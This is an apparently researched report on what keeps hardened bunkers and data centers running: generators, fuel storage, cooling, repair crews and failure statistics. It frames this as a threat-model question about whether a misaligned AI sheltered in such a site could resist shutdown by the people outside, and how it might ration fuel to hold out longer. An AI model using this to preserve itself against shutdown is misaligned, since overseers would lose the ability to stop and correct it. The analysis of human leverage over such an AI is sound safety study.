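# Human crews, maintenance and supplies in hardened facilities, and whether an AI could do without them

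## What is a hardened facility, and what has to keep working inside it?

A hardened facility is a site built to keep working under attack. Most lie underground or behind heavy armour, and they have their own power, air and water. The Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983), a US engineering manual, applies "hardened" only to sites that resist a weapon's effects directly, and lists hiding, moving about and keeping duplicates elsewhere as other ways to survive. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a reissue of a 1986 text that is no longer in force, adds chemical and biological attack and intruders to the threats.

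Command bunkers shelter the people and equipment that direct armed forces. The best known is Cheyenne Mountain, which lies 2,000 feet (610 m) inside granite (Chavana, *Airmen operate America's fortress*). Missile launch centers protect the crews and electronics that would fire nuclear missiles. Bunker data centers are mostly commercial. Pionen, for example, occupies a former nuclear bunker 30 m below Stockholm and has two submarine diesel engines for standby power (Alger, 2012, *The Art of the Data Center*).

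All of these sites need maintainers, the people who operate, inspect, repair and resupply the machinery. The sites also need consumables, which are supplies that get used up, such as fuel, oil, filters, water and food.

That dependence bears on whether a misaligned AI, one pursuing goals that the people responsible for it do not share, could keep a hardened facility running without human cooperation, and for how long. Suppose such an AI is running on computers inside the facility, and people outside want to switch it off. Armour and private generators would make it hard for them to stop this sheltered AI by force or by cutting the power line, but the generators would need more fuel and pumps would wear out. If the AI could not keep the site running alone, how much leverage would people have, meaning the ability to change what it does by withholding something it needs? The researcher Ajeya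 Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves if every human died. A sheltered AI, by contrast, would have only one site to maintain, and people would still be alive outside it.

### The chain that keeps computers running

A hardened site needs power first. In peacetime it normally draws this from the public grid, and the Department of the Army's *Maintenance of Mechanical and Electrical Equipment* (2005), a manual for military command sites, recommends two separate commercial sources. If both fail, batteries power the critical equipment while diesel generators start up. The manual allows one minute for the whole switch to diesel power, and the engines must be able to start using only equipment on the site, typically a tank of compressed air. The site then runs entirely on its own power, which is called islanded operation. Designers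 favour diesels because steam and nuclear plants are inefficient or very expensive at the few megawatts that a bunker needs.

Transformers and switchgear sit between the generators and the computers. Transformers change the voltage, and switchgear, an assembly of switches and circuit breakers, routes current and isolates faults. Control systems monitor all this equipment, start engines, open valves and shut a machine down before it damages itself. They must also divide the load among the generators. The Department of the Army wants running generators loaded to between 60 and 80 percent of their rating, because the sudden loss of one could otherwise overload the rest and shut them down too. Below 50 percent, acid and carbon build up in the engines.

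Apart from the energy that leaves in communication signals, all the electricity a site generates, including what its computers use, ends up as heat inside it. That heat has to go into a heat sink, such as the outside air, a reservoir or the surrounding rock. The Swiss Fort Knox data bunker uses glacial water from an underground lake, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Closer Look*. Outside air is cheap, but a cooling system that uses it needs 50 to 100 times as much air as the engines need for combustion, by the Department of the Army's 1983 figures, and openings that large are hard to protect from blast. The hardest sites therefore send their heat into a closed, water-filled cavity instead. The pumps, fans and refrigeration compressors that move the heat also draw power and add heat of their own.

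Underground sites also have to remove groundwater that seeps in through the rock, and the shock of an explosion can make the rock leakier. In peacetime, wells and pumps keep the water down. After an attack, the plan in the 1983 manual's chapter *Utilities and Services* is for water to drain by gravity alone into a reservoir large enough to take all of it for as long as the site has to hold out.

Fire is worse in a closed space than in an ordinary building because little or no outside air dilutes the smoke. The same chapter bans combustible furnishings and calls for dividing floors into units, preferably no larger than 2,500 square feet (230 m²), separated by fire-resistant walls and self-closing doors.

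The last thing that must keep working is the network, because without it the computers could not affect anything outside. It is also an exposed part of a deep site. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers points out that communication links and entrances must come up to or near the surface, however deep the main chambers are, and that these links and entrances need their own hardening.

The reference site, an imaginary bunker used to make the numbers easier to follow, has 1 MW (a million watts) of computers and a total electrical load of 1.3 MW. The other 0.3 MW goes to cooling, pumps, fans, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Its size is plausible, since SecurityInformed gives Pionen's usable computer capacity as 800 kW, and DatacenterDynamics has reported on construction of a 4 MW data center in a disused nuclear bunker in Lucerne. Under the Army's loading rule, a single generator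 powering the site would need to be rated at roughly 1.6 to 2.2 MW.

### What only the crew needs

Much of the equipment in a crewed bunker exists to keep people alive. The Department of the Army allows 3 lb (1.4 kg) of stored oxygen per person per day. Carbon dioxide in the ventilation air comes largely or entirely from breathing. Chemical scrubbers have to remove it, and the reaction gives off heat that the cooling system must carry away. Breath and sweat account for most of the humidity in a well-built site. Crews also need drinking water, food, toilets and sewage treatment, so a site where nobody lives needs noticeably fewer systems.

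| System | What it does | At a site without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Generators, fuel and lubricating oil | Make electricity | Still needed |
| Transformers, switchgear, batteries | Deliver power and bridge gaps | Still needed |
| Pumps, chillers, heat sink | Remove heat | Still needed |
| Drainage | Keeps groundwater out | Still needed |
| Fire detection and suppression | Stops fires early | Needed, and must act without firefighters |
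| Controls and alarms | Start, adjust and stop machines | Needed, and must act without operators |
| Network | Carries data in and out | Still needed |
| Ventilation | Supplies people, engines and equipment rooms | Reduced |
| Oxygen supply, carbon dioxide removal | Keep air breathable | Not needed |
| Drinking water, food, sanitation | Support the crew | Not needed |

Ventilation is still needed because diesel engines need air too, and their intakes must be protected from dust. Batteries can release hydrogen, and the 1983 manual's solution is to fit catalytic eliminators. The air still needs some drying because moisture also enters through the rock.

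Sending the crew home would save little energy, and the site would lose its repair staff. A resting person gives off around 100 watts, so the body heat of twenty people comes to 2 kW at a site that already has to dispose of 1,300 kW. Military designers have not planned on that trade. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers treats the survival of the occupants as necessary to the mission of practically all hardened facilities, and its example of an unmanned one is a sealed store for materials. A bunker full of working computers with nobody inside would need machinery running continuously, as a command post does, but would be unoccupied like the sealed store.

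### Hours, months and indefinite running

How long a site can last depends on what it is cut off from. In sealed mode, it shuts its doors and outside air intakes, recirculates its air, and draws on protected fuel tanks and heat sinks. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers expects the attack itself to last from minutes to days. During that time, the pressing limits are heat and, if there is a crew, breathable air.

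Once the intakes are open again, a site can run for weeks or months if its stores are large enough. Its designers set this limit when they size the fuel tanks and, where cooling towers evaporate water, the water tanks. The Corps calls it "disaster conditions" when a site has stopped because of damage or because it has run out of cooling water, fuel or oxygen.

Bigger fuel tanks do not let a facility run indefinitely, because machines break while there is still plenty of fuel. The Department of the Army's *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems* (2007) states that, even with the best technology, it is economically impractical, "if not technically impossible", to design a power plant that never fails over weeks or months of operation. The Corps likewise assumes that long missions will involve minor repairs and resupply. An estimate of endurance based only on fuel therefore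 leaves out equipment failure.

### Measuring failure and repair

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the average time that a machine runs before it fails. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time needed to return it to service, including the wait for parts and for someone who knows how to fit them. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, recommend an MTTF of 1,100 hours, or about 46 days of continuous running, for a well-maintained emergency diesel generator.

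The chance that a machine is still running after a time t, with no repairs, is

R(t) = exp(−t/MTTF)

where exp is the exponential function. For one such generator over two weeks (336 hours), R = exp(−336/1,100), or about 74 percent. Over 30 days it is 52 percent. At 1,100 hours it is only 37 percent, so most machines do not reach the "average" life: a minority of long survivors pulls the mean up.

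The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having more machines than the load requires so that one can fail without stopping the site. If two of these generators run side by side and either can carry the full load, the site loses power only if both fail. Its chance of getting through two weeks is then 93 percent, but without repairs its chance of getting through 90 days is 26 percent.

Repair changes this far more than a third generator would. If maintainers can return a failed generator to service in 48 hours, the site loses power only if the other also fails within those 48 hours, a risk of about 4 percent each time. The risk therefore depends on the MTTR, but published repair times come almost entirely from ordinary conditions, with suppliers open and roads clear. Marqusee and Stringer advise planners that in a long grid outage, depending on parts and labour, they may have to assume a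 failed generator will stay out of service until the grid returns.

Redundancy also adds maintenance work. In an example from the Department of the Army's 2007 manual, duplicating a pair of components raises the chance that the system will run for ten hours without failing from 97.5 to 99.9 percent, but it doubles the expected number of component failures, from 2,500 to 5,000 per million operating hours. Someone has to repair or replace each failed component, or the redundancy is gradually lost.

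The arithmetic for two generators assumes that they fail independently, but often they do not. In a common-cause failure, one event or defect disables several redundant machines together. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, cautions that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes. Water in a shared fuel tank, for example, would stop both generators, however reliable each one was. The Department of the Army's 2005 manual requires redundant systems to be of the same design, which keeps the store of spare parts small but also means that the machines share the same defects.

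The survival formula also assumes a constant failure rate, so a generator that has run for a month is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. NIST's *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, recommends this model for the long middle of a machine's life, when early defects and wear-out are not a concern. Gears and bearings often don't fit the model. Whole systems tend to fit it anyway because, according to the Department of the Army's 2007 manual, they are repairable and so contain a mixture of old and new parts at any moment. At a site that nobody repairs, all the parts age together, so the formula will probably overestimate the chance of survival. The 1,100-hour figure also depends on maintenance. Marqusee and Stringer found that it can be as low as 50 hours for badly maintained generators, which would cut the chance of a two-week run from 74 percent to about one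 in 800.

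## How many people run one, and how often do they cause failures?

The 721st Civil Engineer Squadron ran and repaired the generators and the rest of the plant at Cheyenne Mountain for many years. When the Air Force reactivated the squadron in July 2012, it had 117 members, all government civilians (Johnson, *721st MSG activates squadron, appoints leadership*).

They maintained the site for a much larger population. *Fifty Years of Mission in the Mountain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2016) reported that between 350 and 580 people were inside the mountain at any given time. The squadron's headcount may have changed since 2012. *721st MSG inactivates, realigns with 21st MSG* (Kenney, 2019) reports that the Air Force merged the squadron's parent group into the one at nearby Peterson Air Force Base, partly to save command and staff posts.

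### What the crew at Cheyenne Mountain does

Staff in a control center oversee power, heating, ventilation, air conditioning and water. Chavana reports that they can use a point-and-click display to call up any room or system in the complex and look for faults. An AI with access to such a display could do much of the monitoring and switching.

Repairs require manual work. In March 2026 the Space Force advertised for a mechanic to work on the mountain's 12 MW power plant. U.S. Space Force's *Powered Support Systems Mechanic* (2026) requires the mechanic to lift 50 pounds (23 kg) alone, climb tall ladders and crawl through tight spaces. In an emergency, operators "rack" circuit breakers, sliding the heavy units in and out of their cabinets. The mechanic is on call at all hours, and the Space Force classes the job as one that must stay filled in a national emergency.

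The same notice lists skill in adapting, reverse engineering or fabricating parts for obsolete equipment that its manufacturer no longer supports. Stocking spares would not remove that need, because some parts are no longer sold and someone has to measure the broken part and make a replacement.

Other trades work alongside the power mechanics. ClearanceJobs lists openings for an electrician and for a refrigeration and air conditioning mechanic who can also calibrate electronic and pneumatic controls. Raven Rock, a second American bunker, has its own operations and maintenance division. Raven Rock Mountain Complex's *Air Conditioning Equipment Mechanic* (2026) describes a single job covering refrigeration, water distribution and ventilation.

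People also take over when a machine fails. A hydraulic pump normally closes each of Cheyenne Mountain's 25-ton blast doors in 30 to 45 seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that people can close a door by hand in four and a half minutes without the pump.

Even with a large permanent staff, the site brought in a specialist company for the heaviest work on its engines. In 2022 the Space Force hired Cooper Machinery Services, which supplies parts and repairs for engines of this make, to overhaul two of the six main generators. According to Power Progress' *Cooper overhauling Space Force gen-sets* (2022), the contract covered the engines, new windings for the alternators and new control panels, and the work was to run through 2023.

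The mountain also has its own fire department, which had 22 members, all civilians, at the time of Dahl's *Cheyenne Mountain firefighters face unique challenges*. They run to fires carrying their gear because there is little room for fire engines inside. Smoke can't escape on its own, so the firefighters need the civil engineers to turn on vents near the fire, and the first few minutes are the worst. New recruits can take months to learn their way around.

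Much of the department's work is prevention. Its chief told Swartzell, in *CMAFS fire department trains hard, works with community*, that his team tracks construction and any activity that might let fumes build up. City and county fire departments have agreed to help if a fire overwhelms the department, but in sealed mode only the people already inside could help. Christian reports in *CMAFS SFS trains with Fire Department* that some of the station's guards have trained as auxiliary firefighters, an idea an officer borrowed from the Navy, where everyone on a ship learns to fight fires.

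The Air Force has changed who employs the maintainers. It disbanded the squadron on February 1, 2004 and gave some of the work to a private contractor. A government notice of that month, reproduced by SAM Daily (2004), barred foreign companies, even as subcontractors, because the work gave access to the facilities. A directive of April 2011 brought the jobs back into government, and the squadron returned the following year. Johnson reports that the group's commander said at the ceremony that the Air Force needed the mountain's reliability and endurance more than it had in the past. That is a reason to value the crew, but not evidence that the contractor had done badly. The plant needed people with the same skills and access under either arrangement.

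### Why one post takes about five people

Much of this work has to be available at three in the morning. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes

168 / 40 = 4.2 people

before anyone goes on holiday. Suppose each person is away for eight weeks a year, counting leave, public holidays, sickness and training. That leaves 44 weeks of 40 hours, or 1,760 hours, to set against the 8,760 hours in a year. The answer rises to 8,760 / 1,760, or almost exactly five.

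If all 117 members of the squadron had worked rotating shifts, about 23 would have been on duty at any moment. The real number at night was probably lower, since inspections, planned repairs and engineering are mostly daytime work. If the 22 firefighters had worked 40-hour weeks, only four would have been on duty at a time. But firefighters often work longer weeks of 24-hour shifts, so the mountain may well have had more.

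A small site cannot cut its staff in proportion to its load. Cheyenne Mountain's six generators can produce a total of 10.5 MW, about eight times the load of the reference site, but the reference site would need more than an eighth of the staff. Keeping one operator at the controls and one mechanic within reach, day and night, takes ten employees. The two on duty might not know how to repair a chiller or reprogram a switchgear controller, so the site would also need specialists, on staff or under contract.

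In an emergency, four people could keep both posts at the reference site filled for a while, with two people per post each working 12 hours a day, seven days a week. If one of them fell ill, a post would be empty for half of each day or someone would have to work around the clock. Tired people also make more mistakes, and the Uptime Institute, a company that certifies and surveys data centers, lists fatigue among the sources of human error.

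An AI could fill the operator's post without shifts, leave or sleep. That would reduce the reference site's staff of ten by about five. The site would still need mechanics and visiting specialists.

### Data centers compete for the same trades

Commercial data centers use much of the same machinery, and many struggle to staff it. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53 percent of 607 operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent a year earlier. A third had trouble keeping staff; 28 percent had lost people to competitors and 10 percent to employers outside the industry.

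The shortages are in the trades that a bunker needs most. Of 572 operators, 38 percent reported a skills gap in electrical work, up from 25 percent in 2023, and 34 percent reported one in mechanical work. These percentages count operators that reported a gap, not vacant jobs or understaffed shifts.

A military bunker recruits from an even smaller pool, because its mechanics must be citizens and hold a security clearance. Newcomers also take time to become useful. Breeden's *Mountain, man legacies intertwined* profiles Earl Clelland, a power systems mechanic who had worked at Cheyenne Mountain for nearly 30 years and called himself its encyclopedia. It is hard for a new mechanic or a machine to replace knowledge like his quickly.

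Most operators would let AI monitor the plant but not yet control it. Uptime asked 613 of them which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system. Seventy-one percent would let it analyze sensor data and alarms, but only 31 percent would let it control equipment, for example by adjusting cooling temperatures within set limits, and 16 percent would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment. The survey measured what operators would permit, not what an AI could do if it gained access without permission. Still, the answers suggest that a sheltered AI in a typical data center would find it easier to read the plant's sensors than to control its machines.

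### How often staffed sites fail

Uptime's surveys are the best-known public source of figures on data center failures, but the figures depend heavily on the surveys' definitions. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that half of 754 operators said their organization had suffered an "impactful" outage in the past three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. In the newer survey, from spring 2026, the share fell again, to 47 percent of 715 respondents.

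About seven in ten of the operators that had an "impactful" outage rated their worst one as negligible or minimal, and only one in ten called it serious or severe. This means about 5 percent of all operators had a serious or severe outage in three years.

If half of organizations have an outage within three years, and the rate is constant, the survival formula gives an average time between outages of 3 / ln 2, or about 4.3 years. A single emergency generator, running continuously, averages 46 days before failing. Redundancy, repair and the public grid together account for the difference, and the survey doesn't separate their effects. The 50 percent figure is for organizations, many of which run several sites, so the average for one site is probably longer.

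In the 2025 survey, 45 percent of 96 operators said power was the main cause of their most recent impactful outage. In 2026, 56 percent of 85 operators did. Power was far ahead of any other cause in both years. The rise may be due to chance, because the samples are small and each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Uptime attributes these outages to the site's own equipment rather than the public grid, because it expects a resilient data center to keep running without the grid. It asked 129 operators for the most common causes of their power-related outages, allowing up to three answers. Uninterruptible power supplies, the battery units that provide power until the generators start, were chosen by 39 percent. Another 34 percent chose the switches that transfer the load between power sources, and 28 percent chose the generators, and a bunker also depends on all three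 kinds of equipment.

In an Uptime survey of 220 respondents, 92 percent said human error had contributed at least a little to any significant, serious or severe outage over three years. They split almost evenly between calling its contribution minor, moderate and major, so about six in ten of all respondents considered it more than a minor factor. Uptime's own long-run estimate is lower, with human error playing some part in between two-thirds and four-fifths of major outages.

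Uptime treats human errors as contributors to outages rather than root causes, because they are hard to separate from other causes. If a mechanic leaves a valve closed after a test and the generator later fails to start, the outage is usually recorded as a power failure. A software defect that a tester missed could count as either human error or a software fault.

### What "human error" includes

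Another question asked for the most common forms human error had taken, and each of the 199 respondents who answered could choose up to three. The right-hand column below is an inference about what would happen to each kind of error if the staff left and nobody replaced them.

| Form of human error | Share choosing it | If the staff left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not follow procedures | 59% | Ends, along with the work itself |
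| The procedures were wrong | 36% | Could persist in automated instructions |
| Installation problems | 25% | No new ones, but old faults remain |
| Problems while in service | 25% | Depends on the problem |
| Too few staff | 23% | Gets worse |
| Preventive maintenance at the wrong intervals | 16% | Maintenance stops |
| Design faults or omissions | 16% | Unchanged |

The most common answer fits the ordinary idea of human error, in which a technician skips a step, but several others do not. Nearly a quarter of respondents blamed understaffing, and a designer's mistake remains in the building even when the staff leave.

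Maintenance itself can cause serious failures. Late in 2025, a procedural error during work on a cooling system shut down a chiller at a CyrusOne data center and disrupted trading at CME, the American derivatives exchange, for 11 hours. Earlier that year in South Korea, a lithium-ion battery overheated while workers were removing it from a government facility, and the resulting fire disrupted hundreds of systems and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. Donnellan and colleagues list both among ten examples of major publicly reported outages in 2025.

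In the 2026 survey, 89 percent of operators who had suffered an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. Hindsight probably inflates that number, since the right action is easier to see once the fault is known. Even if the number is accurate, it supports running sites more carefully, but it isn't evidence that removing the staff would prevent outages.

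Automatic equipment also causes outages. The share of outages that operators attributed to fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points in the 2025 survey, though that is only about six respondents in a sample of 96. Uptime suggests accidental activation as one possible reason for the rise. A false alarm that a technician could clear in minutes might shut down an unattended site permanently, unless its controls could identify the alarm as false and restart the plant.

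### The failures that people prevent

The survey behind the 92 percent figure included only respondents who had already had an outage, and it did not count failures that staff prevented, such as a generator that would have failed if a mechanic had not noticed a leak. The figure therefore cannot show that a site would run better with nobody in it.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a site develops 100 faults in ten years, each of which would stop the site if nobody fixed it. The crew fixes 99 of them in time, but its own mistakes cause nine outages. The site then has ten outages, 90 percent of them caused by people. Without the crew, those nine outages would not happen, but the first of the 100 faults would stop the site because nobody would be there to fix it.

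Different numbers would give the opposite result. If five such faults arose in ten years and the crew caught four of them but caused nine outages, the site would have ten outages with people and five without. Telling which case applies requires a count of the faults that the crew caught, which outage surveys do not include. The comparison also assumes that the site can be restarted after each failure, which may not be possible in an empty building.

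Uptime has some of the missing information. Its members report incidents to it in confidence, and most of those incidents, many of them near misses, never became outages. Donnellan and colleagues leave them out of the analysis. Even a published count of near misses would be incomplete, because a routine oil change that prevents a breakdown isn't recorded as an incident.

Cheyenne Mountain had a much larger near miss in May 1976, when it ran entirely on its own diesels and had no uninterruptible power supply. Oil from a ruptured pipe leaked onto a hot exhaust manifold, and the fire destroyed the power plant. Clelland told Breeden that the crew transferred the load to the single commercial power line and kept the site working on it until August, while a new plant was built in three months, six months ahead of schedule. He recalled that most people in the mountain did not know about the change.

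He says the mission never stopped, so a survey of outages would have missed the loss of an entire power plant. His account doesn't show whether people made the site safer overall, because better maintenance might have kept the pipe from bursting. But the recovery required a crew that could switch the supply, builders who could get in, and a power line from outside.

Direct comparisons between staffed and unstaffed equipment are rare. Computers in sealed capsules have failed less often than similar ones in ordinary data centers, but a capsule that draws its power from shore has no diesel engines to maintain. A bunker cut off from the grid has to run diesel engines continuously, and somebody has to deliver the fuel.

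## How long can it run on its own diesel?

A large diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres of fuel for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it makes. The reference site has a load of 1,300 kW, so each day it needs

1,300 kW × 24 h × 0.27 l/kWh ≈ 8,400 litres

of diesel, or about 1.5 million litres in six months. That would fill a cube 11.5 m on each side. If a road tanker carries 30,000 litres, a site with small tanks needs a delivery every three or four days, and filling a six-month store takes about 50 loads.

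Anyone who can excavate a bunker can excavate space for that much fuel. Keeping the fuel usable for years before it is needed is harder, and keeping the engines running until the fuel runs out is harder still.

### Storing diesel for years

Diesel spoils slowly, usually starting with water in the tank. As a tank cools or empties, it draws in moist air, and the moisture condenses on the walls and sinks to the bottom. Bacteria and fungi live where the water meets the fuel, feeding on the diesel and producing slime that clogs filters and acids that corrode steel. Oxygen also reacts with the fuel to form gum and fine sediment, faster if the tank is warm or the pipework contains copper. Biodiesel blends tend to age faster than pure petroleum diesel.

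Untreated diesel commonly keeps for six months to a year. Clean, dry, cool fuel with stabilizing additives can last several years, and an underground tank helps because its temperature is low and steady. Maintainers still have to drain water from the bottom of the tank and send samples to a laboratory, typically at least once a year. They also "polish" the fuel by circulating it through filters and water separators. Pumps can do this on a timer, but a person has to change the filters.

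Most sites refresh some of their fuel by burning it in test runs, but this uses little of a six-month store. Marqusee and Stringer note that emergency generators usually run for less than 100 hours a year. At 100 hours a year, the reference site would burn 35,000 litres annually and take 43 years to use up its store. To replace all the fuel every three years, its owners would each year have to sell or burn half a million litres and bring in 17 tankers of new diesel.

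Once the site is cut off, further aging of the fuel matters less, because the engines use up the store within six months. The fuel's condition on the first day matters a great deal, and it depends on how well people maintained the fuel in the years before. Water and sediment collect at the bottom of the tanks, so the filters are likely to clog most often when the tanks are nearly empty.

### What the failure records cover

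Marqusee and Stringer recommend a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 1,100 hours for a well-maintained emergency generator, a figure they got by combining two sets of records. One covers a fleet of generators that PowerSecure, an American microgrid operator, ran between 2016 and early 2019. Stephen Fehr compiled the other from maintenance logs for a doctoral thesis that the US Navy supported.

Marqusee and Stringer also had records from American nuclear plants, which must report how their emergency diesels perform, and from a study that followed 147 generators in Hong Kong buildings for an average of five years. The Hong Kong generators were poorly maintained, which Marqusee and Stringer call "all too common". A fifth data set, from a US Army reliability program, covers more than 200 sites but doesn't include running hours, so it can't be used to calculate an MTTF.

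The survival formula assumes that the generator is already running. Two more factors give its chance of powering a site through a whole outage of length t:

S(t) = A × (1 − F) × exp(−t/MTTF)

where A is the chance that the machine is not already out of service when the outage begins, and F is the chance that it fails to start. For well-maintained sets, Marqusee and Stringer recommend 99.5 percent for A and put F at just under 1 percent. Over two weeks, S = 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.74, or about 73 percent.

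The table applies the same formula, with the same values of A and F, to each set of records. The columns for 90 and 180 days are extrapolations.

| Records | Generator-years observed | MTTF (hours) | Two weeks | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong buildings, poorly maintained | 790 | 61 | 0.4% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| US nuclear plants | 1,790 | 636 | 58% | 3% | 0.1% |
| PowerSecure | 5,327 | 942 | 69% | 10% | 1% |
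| Fehr | 1,281 | 1,662 | 81% | 27% | 7% |
| Recommended value | PowerSecure and Fehr combined | 1,100 | 73% | 14% | 2% |

Even a well-maintained single engine is therefore unlikely to run for three months. Its estimated chance of lasting 90 days ranges from 3 to 27 percent, depending on which records are used, and a six-month run is unlikely with any of them.

The nuclear figure is surprisingly low for an industry that depends on these machines. Marqusee and Stringer left it out of their average because those engines are mostly larger than the ones ordinary facilities buy. The nuclear engines started more reliably than the commercial ones, failing 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.94 percent for PowerSecure's. Marqusee and Stringer advise against applying the 0.3 percent figure to ordinary backup generators, because most nuclear engines start on compressed air, while packaged commercial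 sets typically have battery-powered electric starters.

Maintenance makes the largest difference. *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020) counts a generator as well maintained only if its owner rigorously follows the US military's maintenance standard. It estimates that such a generator has an 80 percent chance of lasting two weeks, close to what Fehr's records alone imply, while a poorly maintained one has the same chance of lasting 12 hours. An AI that took over a site would start with its generators in whatever condition people had left them.

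Planners can also go badly wrong by using the wrong average. The Army's records show one failure per generator every 31,497 hours, but those are calendar hours, and the generator is idle for most of them. Using that number as the MTTF in the formula would give a 92 percent chance of running for 90 days instead of 14 percent.

### Beyond two weeks

Marqusee and Stringer intended their estimates for outages lasting from an hour to two weeks. Ninety days of continuous running is 2,160 hours, more than an emergency generator usually runs in 20 years on standby. The records therefore contain little direct evidence about how such a generator performs in its second or third month without a break.

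The extrapolation could be too pessimistic for an engine with a good crew. Some faults appear soon after an engine starts, so records of many short runs will include a lot of them. An engine that is running steadily, with a crew changing its oil on time, might break down less often than once every 1,100 hours.

Without a crew, the error almost certainly goes the other way. Marqusee and Stringer assume that nobody does routine maintenance during an outage, which is reasonable for two weeks, but over months the missed work adds up. Manufacturers' schedules differ, but many jobs come due every 250 to 500 running hours, or every 10 to 21 days for an engine that never stops.

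| Job due every 250 to 500 hours | If nobody does it |
|---|---|
| Change the oil and oil filters | Soot thickens the oil, acids build up, and bearings and cylinders wear faster |
| Replace the fuel filters | Dirt starves the engine of fuel |
| Clean or replace the air filters | The engine loses power and its exhaust runs hotter |
| Test the coolant and restore its additives | Corrosion and deposits reduce cooling |
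| Inspect belts, hoses and clamps | A broken belt can stop the engine; leaking oil or fuel can start a fire |
| Check the starting system | The engine may not restart after its next stop |

Every day, somebody normally checks the oil and coolant, tops them up, drains the fuel-water separator and looks for leaks. Valve adjustments and injector work are usually due after a thousand running hours or more.

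A 180-day run includes between 8 and 17 oil changes. If the engine holds 300 litres of oil, the changes use 2,400 to 5,100 litres in total. That is little compared with the fuel, but the store also needs a set of filters for each change. The engine normally has to stop for an oil change, so the site needs a second generator even if the first never breaks down. In the Army's records, routine maintenance took an average of 1.7 hours per visit, compared with 37 hours for a repair.

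Missing one oil change would not usually destroy an engine. Designers can lengthen the interval between changes with a larger oil tank, automatic topping up and extra filtration, so a site built to run unattended could postpone much of this work. Ordinary standby generators have little need for such equipment, since in most years they run for only a few days in total.

### A month on diesels at Zaporizhzhia

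Few places have relied on emergency diesels for as long as the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russia's military has controlled since March 2022. Its six reactors no longer generate electricity, but pumps must still cool them and the pools of spent fuel. The plant lost its last outside power line at 16:56 on 23 September 2025, and its emergency generators started automatically, according to NucNet's *IAEA confirms backup onsite power sufficient for 20 days*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had observers at the site.

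The plant had 20 emergency diesels. About a week into the outage, eight were running, nine were on standby and three were under maintenance, United24 Media reported in *IAEA urges swift power restoration*. By 3 October the staff had finished work on the three, so 12 were on standby. The eight running diesels produced 20 to 22 MW in total. Staff rotated the engines and serviced them as needed, according to the IAEA's *Update 318* (2025).

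The engines' own tanks held at least ten days' fuel. Trucks refilled them daily from a depot outside the plant with three large tanks. The depot had received a delivery on 1 October and expected another two days later. At 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating 21 MW takes about 136,000 litres a day, 16 times as much as the reference site.

Technicians reconnected the plant on 23 October, after repairs under a local ceasefire, and the staff shut down the last diesel. Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP* quotes the plant's operators as saying no other nuclear plant had ever spent so long in such conditions. A spokeswoman said the staff had rehearsed their response and planned fuel supplies in advance.

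The 30-day run is consistent with the survival formula, which gives a single well-maintained generator only a 51 percent chance of lasting that long. Eight engines running for 30 days accumulate 5,760 hours. The recommended MTTF implies about five failures in that time, and the nuclear plants' own figure implies nine. With 12 engines in reserve and mechanics on hand, the plant could have had that many failures without a blackout. The run shows that a large set of diesels can power a site for a month with servicing and daily fuel, but it is weak evidence about how long any one engine would run alone.

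The fuel in the engine tanks could not have powered the plant for the whole month. Even the 20 days of backup power in NucNet's headline would have run out ten days before the line came back.

### When the fuel deliveries stopped

Fuel became the main problem in 2026. The plant lost outside power again on 20 August and reported eight days later that it had about ten days' diesel on site, the legal minimum. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the depot's most recent delivery had come in March and that fighting had delayed one planned for May. IAEA observers watched trucks bring in several dozen tonnes from two other places nearby. That is about a day's supply for four engines producing roughly 10 MW in total.

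The staff then cut the number of running engines from four to two and ran the cooling pumps only intermittently to save more electricity. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA's director general warned the plant could lose all power within days. The site also received a mobile generator, spare parts, lubricating oil and antifreeze. Another ceasefire let Ukrainian technicians restore the line on 7 September, 18 days after the outage began, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

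The plant lost outside power again on 25 November. Four engines started, the staff shut two of them down to save diesel, and the plant suspended heating in sub-zero weather. World Nuclear News reported in *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) that the outage lasted eleven days and was the plant's 28th. The plant still had plenty of engines but was short of fuel because trucks could not safely get through. In all three outages, people outside the plant had to agree to let the repairs go ahead.

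### Running less to last longer

A sheltered AI could cut its fuel use too, and more easily than a nuclear plant can, because its own computers are most of the load. If it switched off half the computers and their cooling, the reference site's fuel would last about a year. The engine would still run around the clock and need an oil change every few weeks. A generator sized for the full load would also be running at less than 50 percent of its capacity, where carbon and acid start to build up, so the site would need a smaller one.

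Running in bursts saves both fuel and engine hours. If the AI ran the site one day in ten, the engine would run for 720 hours in 300 days and burn about 250,000 litres. It would have a 52 percent chance of lasting those 720 hours and a 75 percent chance of starting at the first attempt all 30 times, so its overall chance of doing both would be 39 percent. If it ran continuously for 300 days, its chance of lasting would be about 1 in 700.

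Rationing diesel this way would leave the AI off for nine days in ten, unable to respond to anything people did in the meantime. Drainage pumps and controls would probably still need some power during those days, from batteries or a small generator. Rationing would suit an AI that only had to survive until conditions changed, but not one that needed to act continuously.

### Gas engines, solar panels and batteries

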